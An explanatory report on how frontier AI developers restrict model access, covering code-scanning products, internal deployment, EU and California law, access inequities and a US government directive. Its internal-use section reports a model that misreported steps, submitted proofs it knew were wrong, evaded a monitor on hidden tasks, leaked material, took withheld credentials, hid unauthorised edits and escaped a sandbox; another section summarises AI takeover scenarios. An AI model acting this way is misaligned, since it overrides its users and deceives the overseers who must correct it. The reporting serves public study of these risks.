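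Developers can't always separate the useful part of a result from the dangerous part in this way. It worked for cryptography because a replacement already existed, and a bank can install it without knowing what was wrong with the old system. But the maintainer of a program with a newly discovered flaw needs the details to write a fix, because none exists yet.

Secrecy also works only for a limited time. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside America are also doing this research, and announcing that weaknesses exist gives rivals a reason to look for them. The companies are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks. If a model that customers already use could find the same weaknesses, withholding the method would protect people only while those safeguards held.

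### Where does a product's protection end?

Claude Security has a milder version of the same problem. Each finding describes how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, under what conditions and with what effect, and can include a diagram of the attack. The hospital needs this information to decide what to repair first. But an intruder who scanned stolen code would receive much of an attack plan, and could have another model write the program to carry it out. Removing the explanation would help only a little, because the suggested repair also reveals where the flaw is.

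A product restricts its users more reliably than it restricts the model. A code-scanning model that behaves badly could overlook a serious flaw on purpose or suggest a repair that creates a new one. Customers would have trouble noticing that the model had skipped a flaw on purpose. Anthropic explains that two scans of the same code can return different results, so the missed flaw would look like ordinary variation. Human reviewers have a better chance of catching a bad repair, if they understand the code.

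Limiting what the model can do matters more here than limiting what users can type. The Mythos scan in Claude Security reads code and reports on it, while a different model writes the final repair and a person approves it. If the same product let Mythos change the hospital's live system, the interface could look just as restricted, but a misbehaving model could do much more damage.

### How can you tell whether a product narrows access?

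The developer can list the harmful tasks that made it unwilling to release the model, then ask skilled testers to attempt each one through the product. The testers should be allowed to combine its outputs with other public tools, as a real attacker would. If they succeed about as often as people with direct access to the model, releasing only the product has not usefully restricted access. If they do no better than people without the product, the restriction has removed nearly all of the added risk of misuse by users.

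| | What an outsider chooses | Harmful tasks the outsider can still do | Does it narrow access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published proof | Nothing | Only those that the proof itself makes possible | Yes, almost completely |
| A code scanner | The code | Find flaws in any code the outsider can obtain, then seek help elsewhere with an attack | Yes, but less for finding flaws than for attacking |
| A general coding agent | The code, the task and often the tools | Nearly everything the model can do, unless safeguards block it | Very little |

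Most mathematical proofs easily pass the test of whether outsiders could use the output to cause harm without the model. A proof that broke a common cipher would fail, because outsiders could use it to break the cipher themselves. The developer therefore has to test each result before publishing it, rather than approve all of the model's outputs at once.

**The scanner** gives a mixed result. Testers with only the finished product could probably find flaws in stolen code about as well as Mythos could, since Mythos would do the scanning, but they would need another model or their own skill to turn those flaws into attacks. Whether that is safe enough depends on how good the other models are, so the answer can change as those models improve, even if the scanner stays the same.

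A **general agent** does not restrict users enough, because they can still ask it for almost anything even without direct access to the model. A coding agent, for example, takes instructions in ordinary language, writes programs and often runs them, and those programs can send emails, search a network or attack a server.

OpenAI may be considering such a product. Huxiu adds a detail to the staff debate that Mills reported. Without naming its source, it says one idea inside OpenAI was to stop releasing models and let people use them only through Codex, the company's coding agent. Huxiu compares this to selling an automatic vegetable cutter instead of a knife, because the customer puts vegetables in but never touches the blade. The comparison fits a code scanner better than Codex, because Codex users can describe a new task each time.

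Huxiu's insider also cites the first releases of the two companies' strongest cybersecurity models as a precedent. But those releases relied mainly on choosing who could use the model, while Codex is open to the public. OpenAI could still add filters, monitor accounts and limit which programs the agent may run. If it considered a model too dangerous for general availability, those safeguards would have to be strong enough to make public access through Codex safe.

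## Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

A developer's staff can still use a model that the company hasn't released in any form. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Mills's sources said that rapid advances had made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If they are right, some of the danger exists before anyone outside the company has access.

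### Which risks remain?

Limited release mainly protects against what outsiders might do with a model. The table shows what happens to each risk if the company keeps the model entirely to itself.

| Risk | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the model | Much lower, because they cannot send it requests |
| People copy and alter published weights | None, because the company publishes no weights |
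| Someone steals the weights | Slightly lower, because there are fewer ways in |
| The model does harm while working for the company | Little or no change |
| Staff misuse the model | Little or no change |
| AI research moves faster than safety work | No change, or higher |

A thief who copies the weights gets everything that a limited release was meant to withhold, and can then remove the model's trained refusals. The European Union has a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, and Anthropic has signed it. Under the safety chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies should protect their models against at least a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more. Signatories must also keep a register of every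 copy of their unreleased weights, encrypt those copies, and limit how many people can access them.

The code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees and spies. An internal model may have access to a company's private code, messages and powerful computers, which would let it do damage that a customer's chatbot could not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, primarily to an internal OpenAI research model.

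Staff can also misuse a model, and some may have a more dangerous version than any customer does. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards, so that testers can measure what the models can do. Someone with access to one would not have to get around refusals. Background checks and usage records reduce this risk, but they work less well against senior managers, who may control the records.

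The remaining risk is that a company uses its model to build the next one so quickly that its safety staff can't keep up. Suppose they need three months to study each model, and a new one arrives every two months. They fall another month behind with each model, whether or not the company releases any of them. A company that stops serving its best model to customers may have more computing power left for research. In April, Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold for automated research, which is AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

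### What happened after the 24-hour review?

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. Staff could run it in tools such as Claude Code, where a model can write and run programs with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic therefore introduced a 24-hour review and kept the model out of those tools until the review was over.

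The testers gave the model a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents and monitored its responses. Security specialists tried to get it to copy out its own weights or steal the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused, even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

The review also found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor detecting it. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. Research leaders considered the findings and allowed wide internal use from 24 February.

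Over the following weeks, early versions of the model caused several kinds of incident:

- A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation. It shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- It posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes.
- It obtained login details that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it.
- It edited files that it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the record of changes.
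- In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for.

The model did not reach its own weights during the escape, so it could not have run independently of Anthropic. The company is fairly confident that in all these cases the model was using unacceptable means to finish its task, not pursuing a hidden goal. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. It judged the risk manageable, but admitted that it had not known how high the risk was when it first gave staff access.

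Mythos Preview also looked safer than Opus 4.6 in tests of its inclinations. Anthropic attributes the extra risk to the model's greater abilities and the new uses they made possible. A model that misbehaves half as often can still do more damage if staff trust it with more important work.

Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more testing inside the tools staff use. This should catch more problems, but one day is still very short for a review. A company could also widen internal use in steps, as it does with outside customers. Staff might first use the model for work that is easy to undo, then give it access to important systems, and only later let it help build its successor.

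### Could delaying release make things worse?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from about June 2026, argues that companies should not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The post is mainly about AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control of the world, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people. It describes a cycle with two steps:

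1. A company uses an AI internally to develop a more capable one.
2. The company releases the more capable AI to the public. If that AI has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to develop the next one.

The catastrophe happens after a public release, but a safety test just before release may come too late if the AI that does the research in the first step has harmful goals and can do all the research itself. That AI shapes the goals of its successor, which might be able to fake good behaviour, win the political argument over its own release, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful. The post concludes that the decision to let an AI take over research is a better point to intervene.

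In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with harmful goals. By December of that year, company and government leaders defer to the successor. Humanity dies out in 2030, long after anyone could have prevented it.

According to the post, delaying release has several drawbacks. The public and most of the government learn late what the best models can do, so they have less time to respond. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models. People also go without useful applications, such as tools that could help them judge evidence or reach agreements. And the company's insiders gain an advantage over everyone else.

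The guess that a limited release like Project Glasswing misses most of the benefits of a public one seems too pessimistic about some of them. Glasswing's partners learned a lot about what Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity, though they were unlikely to learn much about its effect on, say, AI research or persuasion.

The proposed remedy is close to Patel's 90-day rule, but it covers only models that can do nearly all AI research. The author thinks the best policy would be to release each of these models publicly before using it internally for that research, but says this view could easily change.

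### Would releasing the model help?

Keeping a model inside the company avoids the added risk of misuse by outsiders that comes with a public release, but the internal risks remain. Thieves can still steal the weights, staff can misuse the model, and the model can damage the company's systems. One reader commented on the post that internally used models probably posed a much greater risk of takeover than released ones, and that the real lesson was to delay development and internal use.

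*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts part of this objection. It argues that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is likely to increase misuse after that, because society will be less prepared. The answer may also differ by subject. Biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, and refusing dangerous biology requests hinders fewer defenders.

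One argument for releasing Mythos Preview soon after training is that it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That standard excludes serious harms that don't threaten humanity, such as an attack on a hospital. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws it had found. The case for releasing it at once is therefore weak, even if the general warning about delay is right.

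A release could also speed up the AI research that worries the author, because rival companies could use the model to automate their own work or train their models on its answers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release, and suggests that safeguards could block requests about advanced AI research. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, and some AI researchers objected.

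Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI improves. If a company keeps each model internal for four months, the public is four months of progress behind at the normal pace of research. If AI doubles the pace inside the company, the same delay leaves the public eight months of normal progress behind, and at ten times the pace, more than three years. Staff have long had early access to models. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Such a delay matters much more if the company's models are doing its research.

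The post assumes that AI could soon take over AI research and that the gap between the company and the public could then grow quickly. People who favour delay usually assume slower progress, so that a few months gives defenders time to repair software and safety staff time to study the model, while the public falls only a little behind.

Very fast progress would also weaken the argument for release. If a company went from a useful research assistant to a superhuman system in a few weeks, governments would have little time to act on what they had learned from a public release. The argument is strongest at intermediate speeds, when a few months' notice is enough to change what governments and companies do.

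A company can also tell people about a model without letting them use it. It could report the model's abilities and any incidents to a government, or let outside auditors examine the model. The public would get no useful applications from this, and a report is less convincing than trying the model yourself. However, it would address part of the concern about secrecy without leading to much more misuse. California and the European Union both require some reporting of this kind.

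### What does the law require for internal models?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally.

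Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests.

The public learns more about a model when the company shares it. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new model's risks and intended uses when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to 50 partners for cybersecurity work would normally require a report, but purely internal use would not. This gives a company that wants to avoid publicity a small incentive to keep its model internal.

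Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of these incidents is narrow. Theft of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury or causes a catastrophe in some other way. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview would probably not have qualified.

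The European code is stricter on paper. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include a company's own use, and companies that sign may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A company that found an unacceptable risk would therefore have to fix it before continuing to use the model internally. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

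| | California's SB 53 | The EU's code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Are internal models covered? | Yes, explicitly | The code covers a company's own use, but the Act may not reach every internal model |
| Who gets the risk assessment? | A state office, usually every three months | The AI Office, by the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Must the company stop if the risk is too high? | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, under the code, until it has made the risk acceptable |
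| How soon must it report incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, under the Act |

The code's incident rules are also broader. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But the AI Office may never receive a full report on a model that stays internal, because the deadline depends on when the model goes on the market. It might still learn something indirectly, because the report on a released model must describe how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with other AI models.

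The AI Act, the law behind the code, determines whether these duties apply to a purely internal model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model used for essential work on a chatbot sold in Europe might therefore be covered. This test is harder to apply to a model used only to run experiments for its successor.

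Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, exempts some models used for purely internal processes (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text). This exemption does not cover models posing systemic risk, which include the most advanced and should always have to meet the relevant duties. But the recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that its internal model is still at that stage, even after months of use.

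Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use and sets out arguments on both sides. He proposes that the Act should apply once a company starts using a model internally, unless the company developed the model and uses it solely for scientific research. The Act would then cover a model that also handles legal work or writes code for products. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

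The Commission has been able to fine companies only since 2 August 2026, after the first months of Mythos Preview. In its April article *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted whether the EU had any authority over the model at that point. It also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. CMS considered California's rules relatively light and the state's $1 million fine "hardly a major disincentive".

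## Who gains and who loses when access is limited?

If a company keeps a model to itself, its staff are ahead of everyone else. A limited release also puts some outsiders ahead of others, including their direct competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. It was then expanding Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, at most about 0.1% of that number.

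### Which companies got in first?

The large security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios argues that security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

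Smaller firms could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at that time relaxed safeguards only on Anthropic's weaker models. In late May AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, described the first group as tiny and named three companies in it. The published results are counts of flaws, not contracts, so it is hard to say how much business the excluded firms lost.

The divide between banks with and without access is better documented. JPMorganChase was a founding partner of Glasswing, and by mid-May large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report cited by Insurance Journal (2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises 111 significant banks in the euro area. Its supervisory vice-chair, Frank Elderson, said in a 13 May interview that euro area banks had no access to the model (ECB, *Market fragmentation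 is banks’ real constraint*, 2026).

Elderson told European banks that lacking access to Mythos was no excuse for inaction. He said they should use the AI tools they had to search for flaws and repair even minor ones at once, because Mythos could combine several into a serious attack. He also suggested that they watch what banks with access were prioritising, so they would have to learn second-hand.

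European officials wanted more than that. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said in April that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports. According to Banking Exchange, the European Commission sought a way for European banks and companies to test their defences with the model.

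In May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) describes this as a response to concern that EU banks would learn nothing about the model. A briefing can explain what kind of attack to expect but cannot identify the flaw in a particular bank's payment system.

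Glasswing's June expansion went beyond the US, but Anthropic did not mention banking among its examples of newly represented industries. Linklaters (2026) reports that in July the ECB asked significant banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The banks had to prepare for models like Mythos whether or not they had access to one.

Being American did not guarantee access either. Independent Banker's *ICBA ensures community bank perspective is represented in AI security discussions* describes how the trade body for small US banks took their concerns to Glasswing's members and formed its own advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. A small bank outside the project has to rely on its suppliers' fixes, which do not cover systems the bank built itself.

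Many open-source maintainers received the model's findings without being able to use the model. Anthropic had reported flaws in 281 projects by late May, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, with an average of nearly six per project. Users of this software benefit from each repair, but the maintainers do the extra work.

### What causes the access gap?

The access gap is the difference between the best models a developer uses itself and the best that outsiders can use. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, deals mainly with safety researchers, auditors and others outside the leading companies who try to reduce the risks of AI. It lists five causes of the gap, from most to least severe in its author's view.

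| Cause | How it holds outsiders back | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The best model never comes out, or goes only to a few partners | The research version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Delay | Staff use the model for months first | Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5 |
| Safeguards | The public version refuses work that staff can do | Fable's blocks on security and biology requests |
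| Price and usage limits | Outsiders cannot afford to use the model as heavily | Long research runs that exceed a subscription |
| Customisation | Staff can retrain the model for a task, and outsiders cannot | A safety researcher who needs a specially trained version |

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, gives figures for the fourth cause. A 36-hour research run inside a laboratory used 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices. Someone who used a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. A university group could pay for one such run through the API, but 100 would cost $125,000, and the group could not buy any runs on a model that the company has not released.

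Ordinary customers mostly lose time or money, as they did with the short wait and subscription price for Gemini 4 Carbon. A bank loses much more if it can't search its own systems while attackers may soon be able to search them.

Safeguards can obstruct people who have no interest in hacking or pathogens. The post's author doubted that safeguards would contribute much to the gap, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers that refusals were blocking their work. Several readers then complained. One said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for research on AI control, which develops ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing harm. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported that Fable often blocked requests to review documents and think through strategy. These are only a few people's experiences, and Anthropic later narrowed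 its biology classifier.

### Why does it matter which researchers have access?

The same delay puts outsiders further behind as AI research speeds up. The post illustrates this with projections from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In June 2028, the best internal models would make software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while models three months older would make outsiders' research perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 and 9. The insiders' advantage would therefore grow from 1.4 times to more than nine times, even with the delay fixed at three months.

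The author warns that these figures probably overstate the problem, because safety research and policy work benefit less from AI than programming does. The exact dates matter less than the assumption that progress will keep accelerating.

A commenter adds that most of the good safety research may happen outside the leading company. Safety researchers may join the wrong laboratory, since nobody knows which company will be ahead when their work matters most. The leader may also restrict its best model to a small group of staff. On this view, giving outsiders access also protects the company's own safety researchers in case they are excluded from that group.

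Researchers need different access to study a model than to use it as a tool. To study it, they may want to retrain it, examine its internal activity, or write the beginning of its answer to see how it continues. A code scanner built on the model allows none of this, and an ordinary chat window allows very little.

Evaluators would also underestimate how much a model could speed up AI research inside the company if they tested a public version that deliberately performs worse on that work. METR, which measures such abilities, said that OpenAI let it evaluate a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before the model's release. According to a comment on the post, Apollo Research had no equivalent version of Fable. Another reader knew of programs that relax cybersecurity safeguards, but of none that relax the safeguards on AI research.

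Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also discourage criticism. Some commenters thought evaluators should keep quiet about any special access so that other groups wouldn't pester the companies for the same treatment. Others objected that these commenters were arguing on the companies' behalf. A METR employee said that METR usually discusses its access in its evaluation reports and would alert the government if poor access prevented it from ruling out an imminent catastrophe. These practices offer some protection, but the public may still learn of a problem only after the release.

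### What does the developer gain?

Calling a model too dangerous to sell can make it sound very good. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* argues that restrictions could be great marketing, because customers will value the product more when they can finally buy it. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has also said that the label "too dangerous" can work as marketing. Axios points out that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their models' hacking abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals, at a time when both companies were considering going public.

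A restriction can bring good publicity and still be justified. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, by a business analyst, accepts that the Mythos models may be better at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Anthropic's caution was therefore justified. According to AppSec Santa, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. If OpenAI had thought the danger was invented, it could have embarrassed Anthropic by releasing its own model to everyone. This favours the safety explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI may also have copied a sales tactic that worked.

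A company could gain more by withholding its best model and using it to build products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* explains how this depends on competition:

- If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup.
- If several companies are about level, competition drives down the price of access, and the best products earn the profits.
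- If a company has a narrow lead, it may do best to keep its top model and build products that competitors cannot match with older ones.

The article puts Anthropic and OpenAI in the last position. Both already sell products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that compete with those of their API customers. A software company would be at a serious disadvantage if it had to build on last year's model while Anthropic used this year's to enter the same market.

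But the strategy would probably cost the company much of its API revenue, and customers who could no longer rely on the newest models might leave for a competitor. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* asked how the companies could keep growing without selling better models. The author suggested other products, private demonstrations for investors, or government money, and gave only about a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale.

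Patel expects the gap to widen for another reason. A public release requires classifiers, interfaces, legal work and training in skills such as slide design, none of which helps a company build its next model. As research accelerates, each week spent on this work means more lost progress. If the company thinks it could soon reach superintelligence, extra sales of today's model also look trivial. Customers might then see very little, whereas in Big Technology's scenario they would at least see a stream of new products.

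Some employees are currently worried about the opposite temptation, and told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety by releasing models too soon. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Commercial pressure can push a company to release a model or to withhold it, so a decision's profitability does not show whether it is the safer choice.

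### Does limited access concentrate power?

Well before Mythos, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the general objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a regulator who demands such a guarantee will force companies to offer only a narrow service. In his view, people with the full model will have far more power than those with the service, and they can use the model to build the next one faster. Others will try to steal the model or take control of the company. Howard prefers to regulate harmful uses and let many people work with open models, so that they can find and counter threats.

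Howard's argument is convincing about how one advantage can lead to another, but less so about the remedy, because publishing a model also gives attackers the full version. Howard assumes that defenders far outnumber attackers and that openness will help defenders more. That may eventually be true in cybersecurity, but the slow pace of repairs under Glasswing suggests that attackers could benefit first.

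In June 2026 Howard objected more specifically to Fable's limits on AI research. He argued that a company worried about runaway AI progress should stop using its own top-ranked model for frontier research and let everyone else use it (reproduced in Willison 2026). He complained that Anthropic was instead "allowing themselves, the current top lab, to use their top model". Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made a related criticism in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, accepting limits on hacking and bioweapons but not on building competing language models.

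Under this rule, a competitor could use the top model to build a better one, so Howard is not quite right that the frontier would, by definition, not advance. The competitor would then have to stop, and another company could overtake it. The rule would spread power more widely but might slow progress only a little. Howard does not want to slow AI research and was pointing out an inconsistency. That criticism holds, because if AI-assisted research is too dangerous for customers, the developer needs to explain why its own use is safer.

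Delangue argues that keeping models closed creates an "asymmetry of power", and that open models make the world safer by giving more people comparable tools. In one example, reported in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, the company used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by American ones. A defender who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it in an emergency without anyone's approval. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, just as the closed laboratories have in theirs.

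Countries and companies without early access have alternatives. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to a figure given to CNBC. The figure doesn't count people who use closed models through an API, so it is not a share of all AI use. Ng thought that restrictions by Anthropic and the US government were speeding up efforts to find AI that nobody else could switch off.

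The developers say they don't want to hoard the technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of keeping the best models back, telling Big Technology that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." Anthropic said in June that it was working towards general access as quickly as it could, and the release of Fable 5 later that month supports this. In these statements, neither company addressed the stronger models it now uses internally.

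The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a different criticism, that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from making software more secure. Glasswing was partly an attempt to make software more secure, so restricting access and improving security can go together. But the shortage of people to write fixes fits the think tank's complaint that this work gets too little money.

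### How could you tell a safety reason from a commercial one?

Both motives can produce the same announcement. A company's choices are more revealing, especially when the safe option and the profitable one differ.

| What to look at | More likely to be about safety | More likely to be commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tasks | They could cause serious harm | They would help build a competing product |
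| Rejected applicants | They have weak security or an unclear purpose | They are careful, qualified competitors |
| The developer's own use | It also limits its riskiest internal work | It does freely what it forbids others to do |
| Better safeguards | Access widens soon afterwards | Access stays limited for new reasons |
| New products | Other companies can build similar ones | They enter customers' markets while customers wait for the model |

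Anthropic's handling of Mythos mostly fits a safety motive. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable once it had classifiers, narrowed the biology blocks in August, and now charges the same price for both versions. The motive for the limits on AI research is less clear, because they both slow a dangerous kind of work and protect Anthropic from competitors. Patel thinks such limits could be sensible if they stop foreign competitors from using the model, but would make the developer wait too.

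Companies may also limit access for legal reasons. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security researcher, compares Anthropic's checks to those a bank runs on its customers, with closer scrutiny for riskier ones. Helton could not tell whether Anthropic wanted to prevent harm or to avoid liability for it. Figures on how many and what kinds of applicants each company rejects would help more than further statements about motives.

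### How could access be fairer?

Published criteria help people judge whether they might qualify and make favouritism easier to spot. Anthropic published criteria for its free subscriptions for open-source developers. Willison noted that in February it asked for a project with at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on GitHub or a million monthly downloads. Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* now lists broader alternatives, such as 200,000 monthly downloads or 500 other projects that depend on the applicant's work. These are fairer to someone who maintains an obscure component that many programs need. In *Codex for Open Source*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a similar offer in March without exact thresholds.

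Appeals are much less developed. Under Anthropic's terms for the free subscriptions, every decision is final and can't be reviewed. The company contacts only successful applicants, so the others can't tell whether they have been rejected or their application hasn't been read yet. In the Cyber Verification Program, rejected applicants can reapply, and a September letter from Anthropic (2026) describes a form that members can use to challenge a wrongly blocked request. Both options are useful, but Anthropic still reviews its own decisions. An independent reviewer could correct mistakes without requiring the company to make its security checks public.

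Anthropic promised priority to **safety testers and open-source maintainers** but did not reserve a set number of places for them, and those who apply as individuals can get only its lowest cybersecurity tier. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggests that companies admit a limited number of outsiders for safety research, perhaps one for every five employees with access. The commenter argues that companies could do this without much added risk, particularly if they build secure tools for retraining models that their own staff would also use.

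**Free use** is the measure that companies have tried most. Anthropic offers up to 10,000 open-source developers six months of its Ultra subscription. In return, recipients must let the company publicise their names. Developers who want relaxed safeguards have to apply separately. In August Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate that work, starting with a few large grants. Credits let a project run more scans and draft more repairs, but they don't pay a volunteer to take a week off work to check the results.

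## What happened when the US government decided who could have access?

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided who could use their restricted models. That month, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users and asked OpenAI to offer its newest model to a small group of customers first.

### What did the executive order say?

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. The White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30.

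Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The process would test models' hacking abilities to help the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

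In the White House text, the 30-day review comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, first for the review and then for the limited release. News reports often described the 30 days as the period before public release.

The order binds federal agencies, not AI companies. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. But it preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

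### Why did Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and had approved its deployment, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

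On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American hospital could still let its American programmers use Fable, but not a colleague on a temporary work visa. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models remained available.

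Officials gave several security reasons:

- **A way around the safeguards.** Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that Amazon's chief executive passed on the warning.
- **Foreign military intelligence.** Lutnick's letter cited the risk that users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.
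- **Time to prepare.** An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.
- **Unsuitable partners.** Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

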